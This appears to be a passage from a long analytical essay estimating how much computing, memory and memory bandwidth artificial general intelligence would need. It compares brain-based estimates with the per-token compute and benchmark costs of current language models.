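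An engineer who had written vision software replied that this was not a good lower bound. Programs for slow computers, such as a 1980s tomato-sorting system, avoided applying a filter to the whole image. A program could first check one pixel in each block of 16, which leaves 4,800 pixels. With the same 18 operations per pixel, an image takes about 0.07 seconds instead of 1.1. If something looks interesting, the program can go back and check the pixels it skipped.

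The program can save more work on the next image by searching only a small rectangle around where it last saw the object. The engineer had used this kind of cropping to cut the work per image in a real program by a factor of 75. That program went from handling 8 images a second with the whole processor to handling 30 a second with 5% of it.

However, a tennis ball could fall between the sampled pixels. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, a ball 15 feet away is only about four pixels across. The engineer also mentioned modern image sensors that can average blocks of pixels and send only a chosen part of the picture. These would reduce the problem, but the sensor would then be doing some of the computing. The exchange therefore doesn't establish that a 286 can catch a ball, let alone run a general intelligence.

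It does show that the critic's 3.3 seconds is the running time of one algorithm, and that other algorithms can be faster. Catching a ball is also an odd test of Yudkowsky's claim, since he had already conceded that the system might have poorer motor control.

### What the size of the input and output can establish

If the right answer can depend on any bit of the input, every algorithm has to read the whole input to be sure of answering correctly. The 286 can read about 50 million bits per second, so it could not take in the 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second that the cones of one eye can transmit.

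This limit applies only to input that the task requires, and the ball example shows how easy it is to overestimate that. The limit is also very low. If an AGI had to read 10^9 bits every second and did one operation on each, it would need only a millionth of a petaflop. The limit therefore rules out some extremely small computers, but none near the size in dispute.

The size of a task's input and output determines how much data a computer must read and write, but not how much computation it must do in between. A chessboard has 64 squares, each either empty or holding one of 12 kinds of piece, so describing a position takes at most 64 × log₂ 13 ≈ 237 bits, plus a few for details such as whose turn it is. Giving the starting square and destination of the best move takes about 12 more. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so checking every line of play five moves ahead for each side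 means examining 35^10, or about 3 × 10^15, positions. Looking one move further for each side multiplies this by more than 1,000 without changing the roughly 250 bits of input and output. A better program can skip most of these positions, but how many it can skip depends on the rules of chess, not on the size of the input and output.

Different questions about the same input can also require very different amounts of work. To find out whether a 2,048-bit number is odd, a program only has to check one bit. If the number is the product of two large primes, finding them is far beyond any existing computer with known methods. A program may also have to read much more from its own memory than it receives from outside.

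The input rate does at least give a maximum for the storage needed, because a computer could store the right response to every possible input and look it up. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second, ten seconds of input is 100 bits, so the table needs 2^100, or about 10^30, entries. A minute of input is 600 bits and needs about 10^180 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

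This maximum is useless as an estimate for intelligence, though it isn't far above what most conceivable tasks need. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most ways of assigning a yes or a no to every possible input can't be computed by a small circuit. With 100 bits of input, most of them need roughly 10^28 logic gates. Useful tasks need far less computation because they have regularities that a program can exploit, such as the smooth path of a ball. To estimate what AGI needs, we would have to know how much computation those regularities save in science or engineering, and we can't learn that by counting bits.

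## Memory and the speed of reading it

A processor can't do arithmetic on a number until the number arrives from memory. Two machines with the same FLOP/s rating can therefore run the same program at very different speeds, and a machine without enough memory may not be able to run it at all. In a brain simulation that Carlsmith mentions, Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory he needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the brain's connections at every time-step.

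To tell whether a machine is enough to run artificial general intelligence, we need to know at least its memory capacity and memory bandwidth, as well as its FLOP/s. Memory capacity is the number of bytes the machine can hold in memory, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes its processor can read from memory each second.

### The von Neumann bottleneck

Nearly all computers store data apart from the circuits that do arithmetic, so every number has to travel between the two. Engineers call the resulting limit on speed the von Neumann bottleneck. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Cannell, who writes that GPUs of about 2022 could do up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes. That is a thousand operations for every byte, whereas older processors had a ratio close to one.

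A GPU can still reach its full speed if the program does enough work with each number it fetches. *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives the threshold for an H100:

989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second ≈ 295 FLOP per byte.

Suppose a program stores a network's weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. If it uses each weight once per update, for one multiplication and one addition, it does one FLOP per byte it reads. Memory speed then limits the H100, which is sold as a petaflop chip, to 3.35 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or about a three-hundredth of a petaflop.

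This gap has been growing. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Part of the reason is that chips are flat, as Cannell explains in *Brain Efficiency*. If a manufacturer halves the width of the parts, four times as many transistors fit on the chip, but at most twice as many wires can lead off it.

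Fetching data also takes energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reading from a separate memory chip takes about 100 times as much energy as reading from memory on the processor itself. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid separate memory by filling very large chips with fast on-processor memory, but both later had to add separate memory.

A synapse stores a weight and applies it in the same place, so the brain doesn't have to move its weights. Only spikes travel long distances. Cannell estimates that a GPU simulating a brain-sized network would have to move 10^15 bits about three centimeters from memory for each update. At 100 updates a second, this would take 300 kilowatts, about 15,000 times the power a brain uses. His figure assumes that the program reads every weight at every update, which it might not need to do.

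### How much a brain remembers

Byrnes thinks a gaming computer has enough bandwidth because a person has learned surprisingly little. He starts with GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 GB at 32 bits each. He guesses that engineers could compress it to 100 GB without much loss, and that it would still hold 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on. A person's knowledge of these subjects would then take up 1 GB. At least a tenth or so of the cortex mainly stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB.

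As a check, he calculates that storing 100 bits per second for 25 years would also take about 10 GB, though he suspects this rate is too high. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister found for human behavior, the total would be only 1 GB.

Ten gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes gives two reasons why the brain might use so many synapses to store so little. Each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately how to detect edges, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. And since a synapse also does calculations, a fact that the brain uses in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

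The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second, so it could read 10 GB of memory 100 times a second. Byrnes has no tight argument that this is fast enough for human-speed thinking, but he considers it very likely. He points out that people don't seem to search everything they know each time they have a thought. For example, someone may see nothing familiar in a painting until a friend mentions a silly drawing from eighth grade, and then recognize the resemblance at once. If most memories are dormant at any moment, a program could read far less than 10 GB for each thought.

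The weakest step is the guess that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person. One commenter objected that Byrnes was assuming a 2022 language model already stores everything that human-level language requires, and that whether it does is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes replied that people beat such models mainly at working out how to do unfamiliar things, which he thinks depends more on how people learn than on how much they have stored.

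Another commenter brought up Kim Peek, a savant who reportedly memorized 9,000 books almost word for word. At one megabyte per book, the books come to 9 GB. Byrnes thought well-compressed English text might take only 3 GB, but Peek had also memorized phone books, which are harder to compress, and may have remembered details of the pages. In June 2024 Byrnes called his 10 GB limit "pretty shaky" and said he was more comfortable with a limit of 100 GB.

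If the data takes up 100 GB, the card's bandwidth allows only 10 full readings a second, and the data no longer fits in the card's 24 GB of memory. The computer would need five such cards or would have to keep most of the data in its main memory, which the GPU reads more slowly. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusion because he had already allowed a wide margin. That is reasonable if most memories are dormant, since a program could keep the active ones on the card and fetch others as needed, but the extra data is a much bigger problem if thinking requires frequent access to all of them.

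Memory can also set a minimum hardware requirement that better software can't remove. If general intelligence requires a certain amount of knowledge that a program can't compress or work out again when needed, the computer has to store it. Byrnes applies this to Yudkowsky's claim about the 286, which can address at most 16 megabytes. He suspects that 16 megabytes can't hold enough knowledge for a human-level system, and that the processor is too slow to make up for it by recalculating what doesn't fit.

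### Stored information and storage capacity

Byrnes made a second correction in 2024. He had not clearly distinguished the useful information a system has stored from the amount it has room to store. For example, a language model with 10^11 parameters that has trained on a single token has an enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing.

Spare capacity may still matter for learning. Byrnes suggests that a learner tracks a vast number of hypotheses about the world. Nearly all are false, but the learner has to give each a tiny probability in case evidence for it builds up. After training, an engineer can discard the failed hypotheses and keep what the system has come to believe. This would explain why researchers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

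An AGI that never learned anything new could run from the compressed version. But Byrnes thinks a real AGI must keep learning while it works, so it may always need some of the spare capacity. He guesses that fewer than 1% of the spikes through synapses involve updating unlikely hypotheses, and that a much smaller, compressed store would be enough for the rest.

His guess reduces how often the machine has to read the large store, but not the size of the store. If the store needed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, it would take up 100 terabytes, a thousand times his revised limit. A gaming computer could in principle keep this on solid-state drives. But at one byte per spike, reading for 1% of his 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second would mean reading 10^11 to 10^12 bytes per second, at least ten times as much as a fast drive can read. For his argument to hold, either the share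 must be well below 1% or the hypotheses must be stored much more compactly. He expects future researchers to have many ways around such a bottleneck.

### The estimate of 1.25 million GPUs

The engineer who described a self-driving car's vision system got a far higher estimate from the number of synapses. He used a Scientific American figure of 2.5 petabytes for the brain's memory. Divided among 86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, that is 29 bytes per synapse. Those bytes have to hold the synapse's weight, some changing quantities involved in learning, and its place in the brain's wiring.

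He argued that a computer would have to read all of this about 1,000 times a second. Any neuron might receive spikes at any moment, he reasoned, and even a neuron that isn't going to fire has to look up its synaptic weights to find that out. With NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, which reads about two terabytes per second, the brain would need

2.5 × 10^15 bytes × 1,000 per second ÷ (2 × 10^12 bytes per second) = 1.25 million GPUs.

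At his price of $199,000 each, they would cost about $249 billion. A commenter on Byrnes's essay put the price of the same GPU at $25,000, which would reduce the total to about $31 billion.

The engineer's figure requires 2.5 million times as much bandwidth as Byrnes's original estimate, because it assumes 250,000 times as much data, read 10 times as often. The reading rate of 1,000 times a second is the smaller factor, but it is the easiest part of the engineer's calculation to reduce. If a program keeps a running total of each neuron's inputs, it needs a synapse's weight only when a spike arrives there, as in Carlsmith's count. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 125 to 1,250 GPUs have enough bandwidth.

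The program can store all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together and read them as one block when the neuron fires, so reading only the active synapses doesn't have to mean fetching single bytes from all over the memory. Checking the neurons themselves also takes bandwidth. If each neuron's running total takes four bytes, reading all 86 billion totals 1,000 times a second would occupy about 170 more GPUs.

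However, 1,250 GPUs could not hold the data. An A100 has up to 80 GB of memory, so storing 2.5 petabytes takes 31,250 of them. When the program reads only the synapses it needs, storing the data takes far more GPUs than reading it does. The table compares the number of GPUs needed for each, using RTX 4090 cards for Byrnes's estimate and A100s for the others.

| Estimate | Data | Readings per second | GPUs to hold it | GPUs to read it |
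|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Byrnes, 2024 | up to 100 GB | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| The engineer | 2.5 petabytes | 1,000 | 31,250 | 1.25 million |
| The same data, read only when spikes arrive | 2.5 petabytes | 0.1 to 1 | 31,250 | 125 to 1,250 |
| One byte per synapse, read only when spikes arrive | 86 terabytes | 0.1 to 1 | about 1,100 | 4 to 43 |

One byte per synapse is enough to store its weight, but not which neuron it connects to. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or about five more bytes. Storing both takes about 6,500 GPUs, unless the program can generate the wiring from a rule, as Izhikevich's did.

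### Cannell's thousand GPUs

Cannell also counts synapses in *Brain Efficiency*, estimating that 2 × 10^14 of them store about five bits each, or 10^15 bits (125 terabytes) in total. Holding that much would take about 1,000 GPUs. His figure of 100 RTX 4090 cards, from his exchange with Byrnes, is lower because it is based only on how fast the cards can read memory. The engineer who commented on Byrnes's essay got 68 terabytes and 960 GPUs, which would cost $24 million before the other equipment.

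Cannell argues that compressed data takes more computation to use, so he doesn't think a computer could manage with less memory just because a brain holds little useful information. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but a program has to use all of the network's parameters to work out what is at a single point. A tree or lookup table takes up much more memory, but the program can go almost straight to the entry it needs. If the brain uses its synapses as a large lookup table, compressing their contents to 10 GB could greatly increase the FLOP/s required.

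Byrnes replied with his comparison between the brain and GPT-3, in which the compact language model needs no more computation per thought than the brain. That comparison is too rough to settle the matter. Compressing knowledge clearly can make using it require more computation, as it does with the scene, but nobody has measured how much more for the knowledge a scientist uses.

If Cannell is right, a petaflop each could be enough for a large group of AGIs, but not for one on its own. He writes that the 1,000 GPUs needed to hold one brain-sized circuit could run 1,000 copies of it at once. Each weight a GPU reads can be used for all the copies, so the arithmetic units no longer have to wait for memory. A single copy would leave most of the arithmetic units idle but still need all the memory.

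This works only if the copies share their weights. Byrnes expects an AGI to change its weights as it learns, so the copies would eventually differ. A program might be able to store one shared set of weights and a small list of changes for each copy. But if every copy needed its own complete set, a thousand AGIs would take a million GPUs.

Large AI systems are already routinely spread over several GPUs. According to *DAK* (2026), a language model with 671 billion parameters needs 1.34 terabytes for its weights alone at 16 bits each, which is more than any single GPU holds. If AGI needed 1,000 GPUs, it couldn't run on a gaming computer, but that wouldn't stop a company with a large data center from running it.

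### Counting signals instead of operations

Carlsmith also mentions a communication method, which uses the rate at which signals move around the brain as evidence of its computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of supercomputer performance. In the test, the computer starts at one point in a large random network and follows the links, or "edges", outward until it has reached everything it can. The search involves very little arithmetic, so its speed depends mainly on how quickly the computer can find data in memory or send it between processors.

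For a brain, the points are neurons and the edges are synapses, and each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversal. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by about 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). The American supercomputer Sequoia held the computer record in November 2014 with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, which is within that range. AI Impacts estimated that matching a brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time.

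The comparison is imperfect because a neuron has thousands of links, while a point in the test network has 32 on average. AI Impacts doubts that this matters much, because the search time depends mostly on the total number of links. The test may even be harder than the brain's task, since links in a random network lead anywhere, while many of the brain's connections may be short. But the calculation leaves out all communication inside neurons, and a spike's exact timing may carry information that a simple traversal doesn't.

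AI Impacts also converted the result to FLOP/s. In the few computers it compared, each trillion FLOP/s came with about 1.7 billion TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 9 to 340 petaflops. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio is similar in brains, and there is good reason to think it isn't, because the conversion implies nearly 600 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 for transmitting the signal. The range of 9 to 340 petaflops is better interpreted as the size of an ordinary supercomputer that could move as many signals as a brain, even if most of its arithmetic units were idle.

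AI Impacts presents TEPS as a fairly independent check on estimates of the brain's computation. The TEPS estimate doesn't depend on how many operations a synapse performs. But it multiplies the number of synapses by firing rates, as Carlsmith's mechanistic method does, so an error in either number would affect both estimates.

Carlsmith says communication estimates "may well prove informative" but that he hasn't vetted them. He focused on FLOP/s because a colleague needed such figures to forecast the cost of training AI systems, and because this kept an already broad investigation manageable. He included the communication method mainly to encourage others to work on it.

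### Many small machines and one large one

Communication is also why we can't simply add up the FLOP/s of separate computers. In an online discussion of brain estimates, one commenter compared a single computer doing 100 million FLOP/s with a cluster of 1,000 computers doing one million each. The cluster has ten times the total FLOP/s. But if every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, only one of the small computers can work at a time, so the single computer is 100 times faster.

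Computers working at the same time still have to exchange results. Ten computers form 45 pairs, but 1,000 form 499,500. Nobody runs a separate cable between every pair, so messages have to share links, which delays them. For this reason, AI Impacts expects computers to become more limited by communication as they grow.

A program modeled on the brain should be easier to divide than most, because the weights can stay in place and only the spikes have to travel. Suppose one brain is split across 1,000 GPUs, and every spike has to reach all of them as a five-byte number that identifies the neuron. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, each GPU receives 43 to 430 GB per second. That is demanding but plausible, since *DAK* gives 450 GB per second in each direction for the link between the two processors in NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a data-center product. Putting connected neurons on the same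 GPU would greatly reduce the number of spikes that have to travel.

The same program would not run at human speed on 1,000 gaming computers in people's homes, even though their combined peak rate is about 83 petaflops. A gigabit internet connection carries about 0.125 GB per second, which is at least 300 times too little if every spike has to reach every machine. Messages between homes also typically take tens of milliseconds, while a signal in the brain crosses a synapse in about one millisecond.

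## The computing that current AI systems use

Language models can do a wider range of cognitive work than any other existing program, and the computing they use is fairly easy to calculate. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. For each token, it runs a neural network with billions of parameters, which are numbers learned in training.

### Two operations for each parameter

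When the network processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by a number that depends on the text so far, and adds the product to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition, so

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

The active parameters are those the network uses for a given token. In many recent models they are a small part of the total. Mistral (2026), a French company, lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its model Mistral Large 4, of which 52 billion are active. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the network contains 128 smaller networks, known as experts, and each step uses only four of them plus one that all tokens share. (The preview version had 49 billion active parameters, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*.) The model therefore needs

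2 × 52 × 10^9 ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token.

The model uses as much computation to read a token as to write one. A 75,000-word novel is about 100,000 tokens, so reading it takes 10^16 FLOP, or ten seconds on a petaflop machine running at its peak rate.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares the current token with the earlier ones. Each layer of a standard network stores two lists of d numbers for every earlier token. It multiplies the first list, number by number, with a list for the current token and adds up the products, which gives a measure of how relevant the earlier token is. It then scales the second list by that relevance and adds it to a running total. Together these steps take about 4d FLOP. GPT-3 had 96 layers and d was 12,288, so attention took

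4 × 12,288 × 96 ≈ 4.7 × 10^6 FLOP per earlier token.

GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, so attention added at most 3% to the 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP it used for its parameters. With 74,000 earlier tokens, the two amounts would have been equal. With a million, which is the limit for Mistral Large 4, attention in a network like GPT-3 would take 13 times as much computation as the parameters, and the stored lists would fill 4.7 terabytes at two bytes per number. Developers of models for long texts have reduced the computation or memory needed by comparing fewer tokens or storing shorter lists. But the 2-FLOP rule is reliable only for fairly short texts, and its estimate can be much too low for an AI system that has worked on the same project for days.

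### One user or three thousand

At 10^11 FLOP per token, a petaflop machine could produce at most about 9,600 tokens per second with Mistral Large 4. A single user would get far fewer, because of the von Neumann bottleneck. The machine has to read every active parameter from memory for each token. If each parameter takes one byte and the machine has the memory bandwidth of an H100, one user gets at most

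3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second ÷ (52 × 10^9 bytes per token) ≈ 64 tokens per second.

This uses less than 1% of the machine's arithmetic capacity but is still about 18 times as fast as a person speaking at 160 words a minute (around 3.6 tokens per second).

To use the rest of its arithmetic capacity, the machine has to serve many users at once, as in Cannell's example of 1,000 copies sharing their weights. Different users' tokens need different experts, so with enough users the machine has to read all 1.05 trillion parameters at every step, which takes 0.31 seconds. In that time a petaflop machine can do the arithmetic for about 3,000 tokens, so it could serve 3,000 users at about three tokens per second each, slightly slower than ordinary speech. This calculation ignores the memory for attention, which each user needs separately.

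The machine also needs about a terabyte of memory just for the parameters. An H100 holds 80 GB, so storing the model at one byte per parameter would take 14 of them, with a combined peak of nearly 14 petaflops. Splitting the model this way raises the total bandwidth, so a single user could get more than 64 tokens per second. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that a version compressed to about four bits per parameter takes up 610 GB, and that Mistral recommends running it on four of NVIDIA's B200 or B300 data-center GPUs. No Mac has enough memory for that version. Other people have compressed the model to between 233 and 378 GB, which would fit on the largest Mac Studio, but nobody has published measurements of how much this degrades it.

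In this example, a single petaflop GPU fails because of its memory, although it can do thousands of times the arithmetic that one conversation at speaking speed requires.

### What models of known size can do

Mistral Large 4 is a strong model but not one of the best. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, one point more than GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It came fifth among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the general intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to Journal du Net, the preview version did worse than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at software development in early results, but scored three times as high on a test of legal work. news.at notes that the published test scores come from Mistral itself.

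Companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a table in 2025 with 25 entries for leading closed models, and only the entry for GPT-4 includes a size, 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI declined to state GPT-4's size when it released the model. We therefore can't apply the 2-FLOP rule directly to the most capable systems.

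However, we can use open models to estimate how much computing is enough to match what closed models could do some months earlier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table uses scores from the same data.

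| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | unpublished | unpublished | unknown | 126 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 4.4 × 10^10 | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | unpublished | unpublished | unknown | 145 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | unpublished | unpublished | unknown | 150 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 3.4 × 10^10 | 146 |
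| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 6 × 10^9 | 145 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | unpublished | unpublished | unknown | 158 |

The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen 3.5 Flash uses only 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token but scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, which was Anthropic's largest model six months earlier. At four bits per parameter, a model of its size would take up about 18 GB, so it would fit on the RTX 4090 in Byrnes's estimate. The card has enough bandwidth to read the model's active parameters more than 600 times per second. Epoch's uncertainty intervals for the three Qwen models' scores are each about ten points wide, so we can't tell which of the three is best.

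Epoch also compared leading models with those that fit on one gaming GPU. In August 2025 it found that the small models could match the best scores from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen model with 31 billion parameters scored 71% in July 2025 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4 had scored 31% in June 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

Such tests probably make small and open models look better than they are. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. It also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that run the open models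 for these tests may run them badly.

Doubling Epoch's four-month lag gives eight months, which is close to some of its more specialized results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, from October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Even with an eight-month lag, models that need around 10^11 FLOP per token can do most of what the world's best models could do a year earlier, at least on tests.

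### Cost per token and cost per task

A model that uses little computing per token can still use a lot on a task, because some tasks take far more tokens than others. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In Epoch's data, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, and a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason in this way scored 62%. Both versions use the same amount of computing per token because they have the same number of parameters, but the reasoning version writes many more tokens per question.

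If Mistral Large 4 writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, it uses about 100 times as much computing as it would for the answer alone. The total would still be only 10^15 FLOP, which a petaflop machine at full use performs in one second. A single user on the memory-limited machine, however, would wait more than two and a half minutes.

Models with similar abilities can also use very different numbers of tokens. Lautier reports that Mistral Large 4 scored one point below GLM-5.3 on a coding index but used 47% fewer tokens per task on average. Some systems also split a task among several copies of a model, called agents, and each agent's tokens add to the total.

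The costs are much higher for research. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test of 68 unsolved problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalog of Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most important and difficult. Each model had to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It got one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and could use a library of mathematics papers and delegate work to other agents.

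Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that only one of the five models, GPT-6 Astra, solved any problems. It solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. All 68 attempts together cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different arrangements of agents. It solved three more problems.

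| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the other problems all failed. Altogether, Epoch spent over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Which figure matters depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which problems a model can solve.

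A similar uncertainty affects OpenAI's announcement in the summer of 2026 that a version of Astra had made progress on ten old problems in mathematics and computer science. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, but Willison (2026) took this to mean a limit of $2,000 per problem. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving.

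Epoch's costs may also overstate how much computing the mathematics itself takes, because they include translating each proof into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

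### From dollars to petaflops

OpenAI doesn't publish how many FLOP Astra uses, but Mistral's prices allow a very rough conversion. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million output tokens, which take about 10^17 FLOP to produce. A dollar therefore buys about 5 × 10^16 FLOP. If OpenAI charges the same amount per FLOP, Astra's $218 solution took about 10^19 FLOP. Spread over 15 hours, that is

10^19 FLOP ÷ 54,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s,

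or a fifth of a petaflop. This could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The two companies may have very different profit margins, their hardware may be idle for different amounts of time, and much of the money may have gone on reading text, which Mistral sells at a third of the price of output.

At the same conversion rate, the $220,000 that Epoch spent would buy about 10^22 FLOP, which a petaflop machine running at peak speed could do in four months. A mathematician who solved five problems like these in four months would have a remarkable record.

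Long reasoning makes a system slower but doesn't necessarily require a faster machine. The same is true of parallel agents if they can take turns. A faster machine is necessary only if the task has a deadline, as in Carlsmith's example of writing complex software within an hour. In that case, a system that needs 100 agents working at once needs 100 times the computing power of one agent.

Open models can also do difficult and potentially dangerous work at moderate cost. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. At Mistral's prices, $1,000 would buy about 14 hours of a petaflop machine's peak output.

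### Gains in algorithmic efficiency

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. They have measured these gains mostly for training, and their estimates vary widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to compare how well the models predicted text with how much computing went into training them. The training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of nearly 3 times per year, with an interval of about 2 to 5 times.

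How well a model predicts text is an indirect measure of what people want from it. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues instead used the scores behind the ECI. According to Epoch AI, they combined the trend in capabilities with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more computing and how much from better software. They estimated that the gain from software was about 6 times per year, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50.

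The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, measured something slightly different that month. Its post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 per year after somebody first reaches it. It makes sense for this figure to be higher, because a developer who is catching up can copy published methods and train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, without counting the computing that went into the larger model.

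None of these figures directly measures how quickly the compute needed to run a model falls. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. If a better method lets a developer cut both by the same proportion, a 9-fold reduction in training compute means using a third of the parameters and a third of the data. The compute needed to run the model then falls only 3-fold per token, the square root of the reduction in training compute. The table applies this to a hypothetical first AGI that needs 100 petaflops, after the three years in Byrnes's question.

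| Annual gain in training | Training gain over three years | Running gain over three years | Computing power needed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 5 times | 19 petaflops |
| 6 times | 216 times | 15 times | 7 petaflops |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 64 times | 1.6 petaflops |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 465 times | 0.2 petaflops |

The square root could be too pessimistic. Developers have increasingly trained smaller models on more data, which makes training less efficient but reduces the computing needed to run the finished model. Epoch found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022. Of the two Qwen models with ECI scores of about 145, for example, the one from July 2025 has 22 billion active parameters and the one from February 2026 has 3 billion. At that rate, the computing needed per token would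 fall 30-fold in a year. But this is one pair from a long list, and the smaller model may use more tokens for each answer.

The square root could also be too optimistic. A commenter on the Technical Governance Team's post pointed out that training compute used to be a good measure of total compute, but that this is no longer true for reasoning models. A developer can now get a better score from the same network by letting it write more tokens. Some apparent gains in training efficiency may therefore have moved part of the computing from training to running the model.

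The prices that users pay are more relevant here because they reflect the number of tokens used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Better algorithms account for only part of that decline, because better hardware and economic forces also contributed. The paper also found that much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models, so the best available performance has often not become cheaper.

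### Whether current systems are AGI

If one of today's systems is already an AGI, the amount of computing it uses is enough to run one. People disagree about whether any current system qualifies, partly because they set different standards for AGI.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that leading language models were already AGI, despite their many flaws. They emphasized breadth, since a single model could discuss almost any topic in many languages and follow instructions for tasks its developers had never planned for. Their argument is much stronger now, because Astra has solved problems that a specialist selected for their difficulty, while the models of 2023 were often unreliable at school mathematics.

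*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires an AGI to match a well-educated adult across ten kinds of cognitive ability. It scored GPT-5 at 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models are considerably better than GPT-5, but their parameters still normally stay fixed while they work. A model can keep notes in a file, as the agents in Epoch's mathematics test could, but that isn't the same as the skill a person builds up over months in a job. Byrnes thinks a real AGI has to keep learning as a person does.

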